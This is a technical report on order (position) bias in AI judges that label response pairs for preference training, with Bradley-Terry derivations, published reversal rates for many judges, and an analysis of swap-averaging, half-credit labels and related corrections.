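# Averaging, filtering and calibration against order effects in AI-generated preference labels

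## How an AI judge produces preference labels, and what a single reward requires of them

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust its behaviour in a later training stage that uses comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a preference label recording which response was judged better. When people make the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model, called the AI judge, which receives the prompt and both responses and answers which response is better.

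The judge reads the two responses in some order, and its answer can change with that order. The order effect, also called position bias, is a change caused only by which response comes first. Labels with this effect partly record the position of the responses, and a model trained on them learns from position too. Several corrections exist, and how each one changes a label depends on how the label is produced and how training uses it.

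### From a prompt to a label

When a prompt asks for a summary of a newspaper article and there are two candidate summaries, i and j, software places the article and both summaries in a template, adds an instruction and sends the text to the judge. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, used such a template to compare summaries of 200 science articles from The Guardian. Their judges read each article with a "Summary A" and a "Summary B", had to pick one even if the two seemed very close, and returned the preferred letter and a strength from 1 to 3 in a short machine-readable record. Software then translates the letter back into the summary that stood in that slot. This produces a hard label, which records only the winner.

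A label that names only the winner doesn't show how sure the judge was. A soft label does, by giving each response a probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the template ends exactly where the judge must write "1" or "2", software can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) obtained its labels this way. For example, if the judge puts 0.45 on "1", 0.30 on "2" and the rest on other tokens, the label is 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second. If the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the two probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so even a soft label from one call is partly random.

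Some pipelines have the judge score each response separately instead of comparing two. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline, in which the judge scored responses for most data on a helpfulness scale from 1 to 10. The developers then paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. A judge that sees one response at a time cannot favour a response because of its position in a pair. But this pairing rule deliberately selects large score differences, so few close comparisons enter the training data.

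### From labels to a trained model

The usual next step is a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard construction: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the reward r. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

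The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Its inverse turns a probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.10. In the model, the log-odds of preferring i to j equal r_i − r_j. This difference is the reward gap, written Δ, and a close pair is one with a small gap. The rewards are latent, meaning that nobody observes them and they have to be inferred from comparisons. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

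Training adjusts the rewards to make a quantity called cross-entropy small. For a label q (1 if i won, 0 if j won, or a probability in between) the cross-entropy is

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and it is smallest when σ(Δ) = q. A soft label of 0.6 therefore pulls the gap towards log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. A hard label pulls the gap upwards without limit, and only contrary verdicts elsewhere in the data, or the end of training, hold it back. Once the reward model is ready, it scores fresh responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy (the model under training) towards responses with high scores.

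Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), for example, a judge read 382 pairs of responses twice, and DPO used the 307 pairs on which both passes agreed. DPO still involves a reward, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call the implicit reward in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. It is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. DPO puts differences in this quantity into the same Bradley–Terry formula. With or without a separate reward model, each response gets one number, and training searches for numbers whose differences reproduce the labels.

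### Adding the order of presentation

The formula above has no place for order. The simplest extension adds a constant b, the order term, to the log-odds of whichever response comes first:

- log-odds for i when i comes first: Δ + b
- log-odds for i when i comes second: Δ − b

The judge favours the first slot when b is positive and the second when b is negative. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits this model with a separate b for each judge and traces the model to Davidson and Beaver (1977). *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of term with a different letter.

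Let i be slightly better than j, with Δ = 0.5, and let b = 1. When i comes first, the judge prefers it with probability σ(1.5), about 0.82. When i comes second, the probability is σ(−0.5), about 0.38, so the judge now favours j, although the responses are the same. With a wider gap, Δ = 2, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.73, and the judge favours i in both orders. In general, the favourite changes with the order exactly when b is larger than Δ in absolute value, so this happens mostly on close pairs.

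Treating b as a constant is a fairly strong assumption. The judges that Zarei and colleagues tested tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could switch a judge's preference from the first summary to the second. b therefore depends on at least the judge and the prompt layout.

### What one reward per response demands

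If labels come from a single latent reward, the judge's probabilities must have three properties. Individual verdicts may still vary by chance, as the Bradley–Terry model implies.

**The probability that i beats j must not depend on which comes first.** Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, require that the probability that i wins when i comes first, plus the probability that j wins when j comes first, equal 1. In the example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, the sum is 0.82 + 0.62 = 1.44.

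A single reward can represent the judge's preferences only if they contain no cycles. If the judge favours A over B and B over C, A's reward must be higher than C's, so the judge must not favour C over A.

A single reward requires log-odds to add along a chain of comparisons, so the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. This is because each log-odds is a difference in rewards, and (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C. Equivalently, the odds multiply, a rule that Hamilton and colleagues credit, under the name "transitivity of odds", to I. J. Good in 1955. Conversely, if log-odds add, we can assign one response a reward of 0 and every other response a reward equal to its log-odds against that one, and the differences between these rewards will reproduce every comparison.

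Additivity is a much stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C with probability 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1). For a single reward to fit both preferences, A must beat C at odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If the judge reports 0.75 instead, there is no cycle, and the ranking is still clearly A, B, C. The preferences also satisfy what *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists as strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the probability that A beats C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. Still, no three rewards yield 0.75, 0.67 and 0.75. Cross-entropy training with equal weight on the three pairs would match none of the labels, settling instead on about 0.70, 0.62 and 0.80.

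Additivity constrains hard labels less, because they record only which answer won, not the odds. If every pair has one fixed winner and there are no cycles, many sets of rewards give the winner of each pair the higher reward. However, the data do not determine how large the gaps between rewards should be, and the best-fitting gaps are infinite.

An order effect can break all three properties even when the judge's underlying preferences are consistent. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and let b = 1. Querying the judge once per pair, with A before B, B before C and C before A, gives log-odds of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 in favour of the first response. The order of presentation alone therefore creates a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

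### What can happen when the judge sees a pair twice

The standard check is to query the judge twice, with the responses swapped the second time. If the prompt also allows a tie, these are the possible outcomes:

| Verdict with i first | Verdict with j first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| i | i | same response both times: i wins |
| j | j | same response both times: j wins |
| i | j | first slot both times |
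| j | i | second slot both times |
| tie | i or j | tie in one order only |
| i or j | tie | tie in one order only |
| tie | tie | tie in both orders |

A pair is consistent if the judge names the same response in both orders, and inconsistent otherwise. Zarei and colleagues count a tie in both orders as agreement, which is reasonable because the order made no difference, but this report counts it as inconsistent because it yields no winner for training. Offering a tie option can also change verdicts in which the judge does not use it. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of their judges, called almost no ties when it could, yet with the article at the top of the prompt, its share of verdicts for the first slot rose from 75.6% to 84.5% when the option was added.

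### Chance reversals and order reversals

A changed verdict does not prove an order effect, because the judge might have changed its answer on rereading the same text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, work out how far the two explanations can be told apart. If a judge ignores order and picks its preferred response with probability p on each independent call, its two verdicts name different responses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. If it ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q, that probability is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. A reversal rate above 50% therefore cannot be explained by this kind of chance alone. Below 50%, the rate alone cannot distinguish chance from a mild order effect.

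Both chance and order effects influence real judges. In the example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, two independent calls, one in each order, name different responses 58% of the time, compared with 47% without an order effect. The direction of these reversals is better evidence of an order effect than their number. With the order term, the judge picks the first slot twice 51% of the time and the second slot twice 7% of the time, whereas chance alone would split the reversals evenly. Under this model, the ratio of these two probabilities is e^(2b), whatever the reward gap.

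A more direct test is to repeat identical calls. Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompts three times, turning off sampling randomness wherever the system allowed it. Two judges that answer without extended reasoning changed between 1.6% and 4.3% of their verdicts from one pass to another. Two reasoning judges changed between 11% and 15%, partly because one of them still samples while it reasons. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, combined repeated calls with both orders and several wordings of the prompt, so they could divide a judge's total disagreement with itself among these sources. Call-to-call chance made up 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen judge and 88% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma-3-27B-IT and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest component. The same reversal can therefore need different treatment in different judges, because making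 more calls reduces chance variation but doesn't change b if every call uses the same order.

### The repairs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several of the common remedies, and the rest come from statistics.

- Swap-averaging queries the judge in both orders and takes the mean of the two probabilities or scores.
- Log-odds averaging converts both probabilities to log-odds before taking the mean, which under the order-term model returns exactly Δ.
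- Consistency filtering keeps only consistent pairs as training data.
- Tie labelling keeps the inconsistent pairs but records them as ties.
- Repeated or pooled judging gathers several verdicts on a pair, from one judge or from many, and combines them.
- Order-effect estimation fits b from many comparisons at once and subtracts it.

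## How often verdicts change when the order is swapped

How much a repair changes a set of labels depends on how many verdicts change when the order is swapped. Published figures range from about 10% to 90% of pairs, and the rate for a single judge can vary almost as widely. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict on 21% of pairs in one benchmark and 88% in another.

### Three measures

Those two figures come from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, who measure order effects in three ways.

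Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A tie in both orders counts as consistent here, so when the prompt allows ties, position consistency can be somewhat higher than the share of pairs that consistency filtering keeps.

Preference fairness records which slot gains from the remaining pairs. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two verdicts lean to the first slot (the first slot both times, or the first slot once and a tie once), and let R be the same count for the second slot. The raw score is

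R × R/(R + P) − P × P/(R + P),

which Shi and colleagues rescale to run from −1 to 1. The expression is simpler than it looks. Since R² − P² = (R − P)(R + P), the raw score is just R − P, and the rescaled score is (R − P)/n for n pairs. A score of 0.2 means that changes towards the second slot outnumber changes towards the first by 20% of all pairs. The sign runs opposite to that of the order term b: positive fairness scores favour the second slot. A score of zero doesn't rule out an order effect, because a judge that leans to the first slot on a fifth of pairs and to the second on another fifth also scores zero.

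Repetition stability is meant to separate order effects from chance. The experimenter sends the same prompt several times, takes the share of calls that gave the most common answer, and averages this share over prompts. The study used three repeats, which makes scores look high. With two possible answers, the more common one always gets at least two of the three calls, so the score cannot fall below 0.67, and a judge that tossed a coin would average 0.75. When the calls split two to one, two of the three possible pairs of calls disagree, and the score for that prompt is one third below 1. The rate at which two identical calls disagree is therefore twice the score's shortfall from 1. A stability of 0.95 means that about 10% of verdicts would change on a second identical call. A judge with that stability that ignored order would also change about 10% of its verdicts after a swap.

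### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested fifteen judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, and later added seven more open models. The judges compared answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and on DevBench, which covers software development. Every MT-Bench comparison paired an answer from Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model, with an answer from one of 30 models. Each judge gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench, and the study contains over 150,000 verdicts in total.

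The table shows seven of the judges on MT-Bench. The chance column is the conversion just described, applied to the published stability scores.

| Judge | Verdict changed after swap | Expected from chance alone | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 6% | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 8% | −0.05 |
| o1-mini | 24% | 20% | −0.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30% | 8% | 0.06 |
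| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 22% | 0.18 |

These are old models, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo go back to 2023, so the levels are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between columns is still useful. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation, on the ground that their stability scores are generally above 0.85. For GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet the converted figures bear this out, since swapping changes about three times as many verdicts as repeating. For o1-mini, a reasoning model, they hardly do: repeating the call would account for 20 of the 24 points. (The match is rough, because the repeats covered only a sample of the pairs.)

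GPT-4, by contrast, changes more verdicts than chance explains, but the changes split almost evenly between the slots. A constant b cannot produce that pattern, because it would push most of the excess towards one slot. The order effect must therefore favour the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Differences between benchmarks also suggest that the effect depends on the pairs being judged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either slot on MT-Bench but scored 0.22 on DevBench, while GPT-4 moved the other way, to −0.13. Llama 4 Scout showed little preference on MT-Bench but favoured the second slot on practically every inconsistent pair in DevBench. In a regression on both benchmarks, the identity of the judge, the models being compared and the type of task all helped to predict consistency, while response length added very little.

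### Closely matched summaries in two layouts

Many MT-Bench comparisons are lopsided because some of the 30 models are far stronger than Vicuna. Zarei and colleagues built a set with hardly any easy pairs. They had four large open-weight models summarize each of 200 Guardian articles published between July and October 2025, after the training cutoffs of the models involved. Software checked the length of each summary and sent it back for revision until it was about a tenth as long as the article. Among comparisons that produced a winner, the longer summary won about 74% on the first drafts and about 57% after length control.

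Each article had four summaries, giving six pairs per article and 1,200 pairs in total. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair in both orders. The whole procedure was run twice, once with the article above the two summaries and once with it below. The judges had to pick a winner, so in every inconsistent pair the judge chose the summary in the same position both times, fully reversing its verdict.

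| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Adding the two columns for a layout gives the reversal rate, which ranges from about 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These rates are fairly stable. When Zarei and colleagues repeated the summaries-first runs three times on 50 of the articles, each judge's rate varied by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points.

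The slot next to the article (the first when the article is at the top, the second when it is at the bottom) has the larger share in seven of the eight cases. The exception is GPT-4o-mini with the article at the top, since it favours the second slot in both layouts. DeepSeek-V3.1 is the most extreme example of the pattern, as it almost never picks the second slot twice when the article comes first but does so on a quarter of pairs when the article comes last. GPT-OSS-120b barely supports the pattern in the summaries-first layout, where its two shares differ by one point. Many of its reversals there may be chance, since about 15% of its verdicts change between identical calls and 24% of its pairs reverse.

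The best layout depends on the judge. Putting the article first reduces reversals for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but increases them for DeepSeek-V3.1, so a developer has to measure the reversal rate with the same prompt they will use to generate the labels.

### Which pairs reverse

If the order-term model is right, reversals should be most common when the two responses are close in quality, and Shi and colleagues report this pattern. They compute a candidate model's win rate against the baseline, counting each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win, and define the quality gap as how far that win rate is from one half. When they plot consistency against win rate, the points form a U for every judge, with consistency lowest for candidates that win around half the time and highest for those that nearly always win or nearly always lose.

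Part of the U shape, however, follows from how the gap is calculated. If w and l are the shares of pairs that the candidate wins and loses consistently, the gap equals |w − l|/2. Since w + l cannot exceed the position consistency, the gap cannot exceed half of it. If a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on only 40% of the pairs involving some candidate, the measured gap for that candidate is at most 0.2, even if its answers are far better than the baseline's. Because low consistency forces a small measured gap, the plot alone cannot show that small gaps cause low consistency. The gap is also measured across many questions, so a model that wins half the time may have a mix of clear wins and clear losses.

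Some evidence avoids this circularity. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which a judge's verdicts conflicted less often when the two responses' scores were further apart.

Zarei and colleagues also looked for close pairs by comparing the texts, and found that pairs whose verdicts reversed were only negligibly more similar than consistent pairs. They turned each summary into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and measured the cosine similarity of the two embeddings in each pair, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Reversed pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. With 3,412 reversed and 6,188 consistent pairs, the difference is statistically detectable, but it is only about 0.11 standard deviations. A second measure, based on graphs of who does what to whom in each summary, separated the two groups even less.

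This does not necessarily contradict the link between reversals and small gaps in quality, because similar texts can differ widely in quality. Two summaries can match word for word except that one gives the wrong number of deaths, which is a large gap. Conversely, one summary may describe a study's method well and another its implications equally well, and the two may deserve the same reward despite their very different text. Similarity is a useful proxy for a small gap only to the extent that differences in wording correspond to differences in quality.

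The summaries also vary little. They all cover the same article at nearly the same length, and their average similarity is high in both groups. If almost every pair is close, comparing pairs within the set cannot show much about pairs that are further apart. Zarei and colleagues also read their result this way. They regard position as a fallback that decides the verdict when the judge has little else to base it on, and they cite the earlier finding on quality gaps with approval.

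Pooling also hides differences between settings. In the three settings with the most reversals (DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini with the summaries first), the reversed pairs are more similar by 0.017 to 0.020. In the other five settings, the difference lies between −0.003 and 0.007. Even the larger differences are only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they occur where order has the strongest influence, as expected under the fallback account. The two studies are therefore compatible. Neither independently measures the reward gap for each pair, which a direct test of the order-term model would require.

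### Order terms for newer judges

A reversal rate depends on both the strength of the order effect and the number of close pairs in the test set. If a judge with an order effect of b = 1.4 compares two responses in two independent calls, one in each order, it picks different responses 68% of the time when they are equally good, 18% at a reward gap of 3, and 3% at a gap of 5. The same judge could look very unreliable on matched summaries and almost perfect on an easy benchmark. Fitting b separates the order effect from the reward gaps, at least if b is the same throughout the test.

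*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports such fits for fifteen judges. The experimenters assembled short answers to factual questions from true and false statements so that they knew the quality of each answer. Each judge compared every pair in a pool of 30 answers in both orders, giving 870 verdicts per pool. Positive values mean that the judge favours the first slot.

| Judge | Order term b | Pools |
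|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +1.74 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | +1.08 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | 10 |
| Phi-4 | +0.32 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −0.08 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.31 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 5 |
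| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 5 |

Capable judges still show an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 all identified the five best answers in every pool, yet their order terms are around 1 or higher. They could do this despite the order effect because the best answers were clearly better than the rest and each pair appeared in both orders. The same paper finds that bias correction makes no difference for the frontier judges, but that result is about verbosity bias, the preference for more elaborate answers, so it isn't evidence against an order effect.

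The samples are small. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged a single pool, so their values come from 870 verdicts about 30 answers. The fits date from July 2026 and don't cover models released since then.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on a different task, using 1,000 pairs from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles. They queried each judge in both orders, with sampling randomness set to zero and ties allowed. Two of the results resemble the earlier ones, but the third does not. The paper's order parameter enters the formula with opposite signs for the two responses, so the last column of the table gives doubled values to match b.

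| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes | Order term b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.70 |

The "other changes" are pairs judged a tie in only one order. If the counts cover all 1,000 pairs, the verdict changed on 14% of pairs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 33% for GPT-4o-mini and 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

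DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to neutral in both studies. GPT-4o-mini favours the second slot in both, as it does in the two layouts of Zarei and colleagues, so the direction seems to hold across tasks for this judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, has an order term of practically zero on short factual answers and a very large one on news summaries, where it chose whichever summary came second almost regardless of content. The two tests differ in the task, the prompt and the tie option, and we can't tell from the published figures which of these is responsible. Whatever the cause, an order term measured on one task may be useless for correcting labels on another.

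The SummEval results also show that judges don't always favour the summary next to the article. Zhang and colleagues' prompt puts the source text first, which should favour the first summary, but all three judges leaned towards the second.

### Judges trained on preference data

The judges discussed so far are general-purpose models given a prompt, but developers also train models specifically to judge. They often use reinforcement learning that rewards the model for agreeing with a known preference label, and the resulting model often writes out its reasoning before its verdict. This training can itself create an order effect. If the preferred response appears first more often than second in the training data, a model that always chooses the first response earns the reward more than half the time, whatever the responses say.

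The natural measure for a judge of this kind is accuracy against the known labels, computed separately for each position of the better response, because a single overall accuracy can hide a large difference between the two positions. With b = 1.4 and a reward gap of 1, a judge is right 92% of the time when the better response comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The same judge would score 92% on a benchmark that always put the better response first.

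In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one 8-billion-parameter model to write a list of criteria for each prompt and a second to judge two responses by those criteria. They randomize the order of the responses while training the judge and report that this greatly reduces position bias. When the trained judge labels pairs for DPO, they still query it in both orders and keep only the pairs on which the two verdicts agree.

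## Averaging the judge's answers over both orders

A judge that favours the first slot helps response i in one order and response j in the other. Averaging the two answers (swap-averaging) ensures that neither response gains from its position. The size of the order effect still influences the result, because the order term acts on log-odds while the average is usually taken over probabilities.

### Averaged token probabilities as labels

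Lee and colleagues built their training labels this way, using judges from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family. For summarization, they gave the judge a Reddit post with two summaries, and it generated its reasoning about which was better. They added this reasoning to the prompt and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They then repeated the query with the summaries in reverse order, matched the probabilities to the summaries and averaged them. If a summary gets 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, its label is 0.6. They trained the reward model on these soft labels with a cross-entropy loss.

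The three sizes of judge differed greatly in how often they chose the same slot in both orders:

| Judge | Same slot both times | Slot favoured in those cases | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | first, 94% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | second, 91% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | second, 99% | 62.7% |

These rates come from pairs on which the human annotators were highly confident, so the same judges would probably have higher rates on close pairs. Zarei and colleagues tested newer judges on closely matched summaries, and those judges chose the same slot on 24% to 53% of pairs.

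Lee and colleagues then trained policies and asked people to compare their summaries with those of the model before reinforcement learning. People preferred the policy trained on the largest judge's labels 71% of the time, and a policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. They preferred the policy trained on the smallest judge's labels 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from 71% (p = 0.07). The trained policies also wrote longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates were 59% for the largest judge, 61% for human labels and 59% for the smallest judge.

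A judge that chose the same slot on more than half of all pairs still produced a good policy, but it is unclear how much averaging contributed, because Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on labels from a single order. The smallest judge's 62.7% agreement doesn't show that averaging helped either. Agreement would also be about 63% if the judge's labels were right on 79% of the pairs where it chose the same summary in both orders, and no better than coin tosses on the rest.

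Another of their experiments is close to a test but has the same problem. The smallest judge scored single summaries from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning used these scores directly as rewards. People preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on the same judge's averaged labels in 60% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to skipping the reward model, but scoring one summary at a time also removes the order of the pair, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

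### Averaging scores

Some judges give each response a score instead of naming a winner. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had gpt-3.5-turbo reason about two responses and score both, then do the same with the responses swapped. The response with the higher average score won. (Balanced Position Calibration, an earlier method for evaluating models, also combines judgments from both orders.)

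Averaging works better on scores than on probabilities, at least if the order effect simply adds points. Let the first slot add c points to a response whose score would otherwise be s. The average difference between the two responses is

½[(s_i + c − s_j) + (s_i − s_j − c)] = s_i − s_j,

and c disappears. This fails near the ends of the scale, where a response that already has the top score can't gain any more points. Li and colleagues also kept only the winner, so the size of the difference never reached the reward model.

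Averaging does not correct errors that the judge makes in both orders. In Li and colleagues' study, people checked 500 pairs per category and found that the averaged labels were right on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. After the policy was trained on these labels, human evaluators preferred its responses more often than before, but the rate at which they found a response satisfactory fell by 4.58%. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge, which favored detailed, attractive answers even when they were wrong.

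### One call in random order

Querying the judge once per pair, in a random order, halves the number of calls. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) randomizes the order in every call, although its judges rank five responses at a time and show only a mild order effect. The chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% across positions, compared with 20% if order had no effect.

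With random ordering, i and j are equally likely to come first, so the expected label is the same as with swap-averaging but takes half the calls. The individual labels are noisier. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, the variance is 0.24 for a single verdict in random order, 0.12 for the average of two such verdicts on the same pair, and 0.096 for the average of one verdict in each order. Most of the reduction in variance comes from the second call, and only a little from ensuring that the two orders differ.

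A developer with 1,000 calls can therefore label 1,000 pairs once or 500 pairs in both orders. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) notes that judging each pair in both orders may not be the best use of the calls. Extra pairs can improve a reward model more than cleaner labels on fewer pairs, and randomizing the order prevents the model from learning a consistent advantage for one slot. However, a single call can't show whether the judge would make the same choice with the order reversed.

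Randomizing the order also doesn't help a judge whose answers depend little on the content of the responses. In their work on rubric-based judges, Xu and colleagues tested RRM-7B on an instruction-following benchmark, where its accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. Randomizing the order would bring its accuracy to about 53%, barely above chance.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares balanced, random and fixed orders, with ten judgments per item for each. The evidence is indirect because the paper varies the order of the score options in a rubric, not the order of two responses. Judges' scores agreed better with human scores under balanced orders than under a fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and agreement was not detectably worse in the other four. The gains came from judges with a strong order effect.

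### What the average measures

Under the order-term model, the swap-average is

p_avg = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

Both terms rise with Δ, so p_avg does too. When the rewards are equal (Δ = 0), p_avg is ½[σ(b) + σ(−b)] = ½. The average therefore favours the response with the higher reward, however strong the order effect.

Averaging over both orders can understate the strength of the preference. Suppose Δ = 1 and the order term b = 2. The two probabilities are σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−1) = 0.27, and their average is 0.61. Without an order effect, the judge would have given σ(1) = 0.73. The average is lower because σ flattens out near 1, so the order term raises the probability in one order by less than it lowers it in the other.

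Cai and colleagues give the exact size of the loss. Write t = 2σ(b) − 1 and u = 2σ(Δ) − 1, which both lie between −1 and 1. Then

p_avg − ½ = (σ(Δ) − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²).

The last factor is below 1 whenever b is not zero and the gap is finite, so averaging pulls every preference towards one half, proportionally most when the gap is small. For b = 2, the factor is 0.42 when the responses are almost equal, 0.48 at a gap of 1 and 0.63 at a gap of 2, and it approaches 1 as the gap widens.

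The quantity t is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus the probability that it picks the second. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, use t to predict how much the fitted value of a judge's sensitivity, a multiplier on the reward gap, falls when the fit leaves out the order effect. For close pairs, they predict that it is multiplied by 1 − t². A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has t = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity would be 36% of the true value, even with both orders in the data.

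Real judges show this shrinkage. On one of Liu and colleagues' datasets, the sensitivity fitted after swap-averaging was 54% of the value fitted with an order term for Llama-4-Scout and 71% for gemma-3n-E4B. The team also estimated t for 15 judges on one set of prompts and refitted the sensitivities on another. The ratios of the sensitivities fitted without the order term to those fitted with it closely followed 1 − t², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms.

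A reward model trained on these averaged labels learns reward differences that are too small. This can be harmless if all the differences shrink by the same factor. Reinforcement learning usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a developer can offset smaller rewards by weakening the penalty. Uneven shrinkage is harder to undo. If b differs between pairs, a pair with Δ = 1 and b = 2 gets a label of 0.61, while a pair with Δ = 0.6 and no order effect gets 0.65. Both labels favor the correct response, but the weaker preference gets the higher label.

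### Half credit for split verdicts

Many judges return only a letter. The usual equivalent of averaging is to give i a label of 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and ½ if the verdicts split. The expected value of this label is

½ P(i wins when first) + ½ P(i wins when second) = p_avg.

The equality holds even if the two verdicts are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. In the example with Δ = 0.5 and b = 1, independent calls choose i twice 31% of the time and split 58% of the time. The expected label is 0.31 + 0.58/2 = 0.60, the same as the mean of the judge's two probabilities, 0.82 and 0.38. (Discarding the split pairs gives a different result: under independence, the log-odds among the remaining pairs are 2Δ.)

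Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so half-credit labels and averaged probabilities give the same best-fitting rewards, given enough data. Half credit therefore leaves the shrinkage in place, and it adds noise because each label can take only three values.

The equivalence holds only if the software samples verdicts in proportion to the judge's probabilities. If it always takes the more probable verdict, which is common practice, the labels lose the detail that random sampling would preserve on average. Under the order-term model, every pair whose gap is smaller than the order term in absolute value gets ½, and every other pair gets 0 or 1. With b = 2, for example, pairs with gaps of 0.1 and 1.9 would both get ½.

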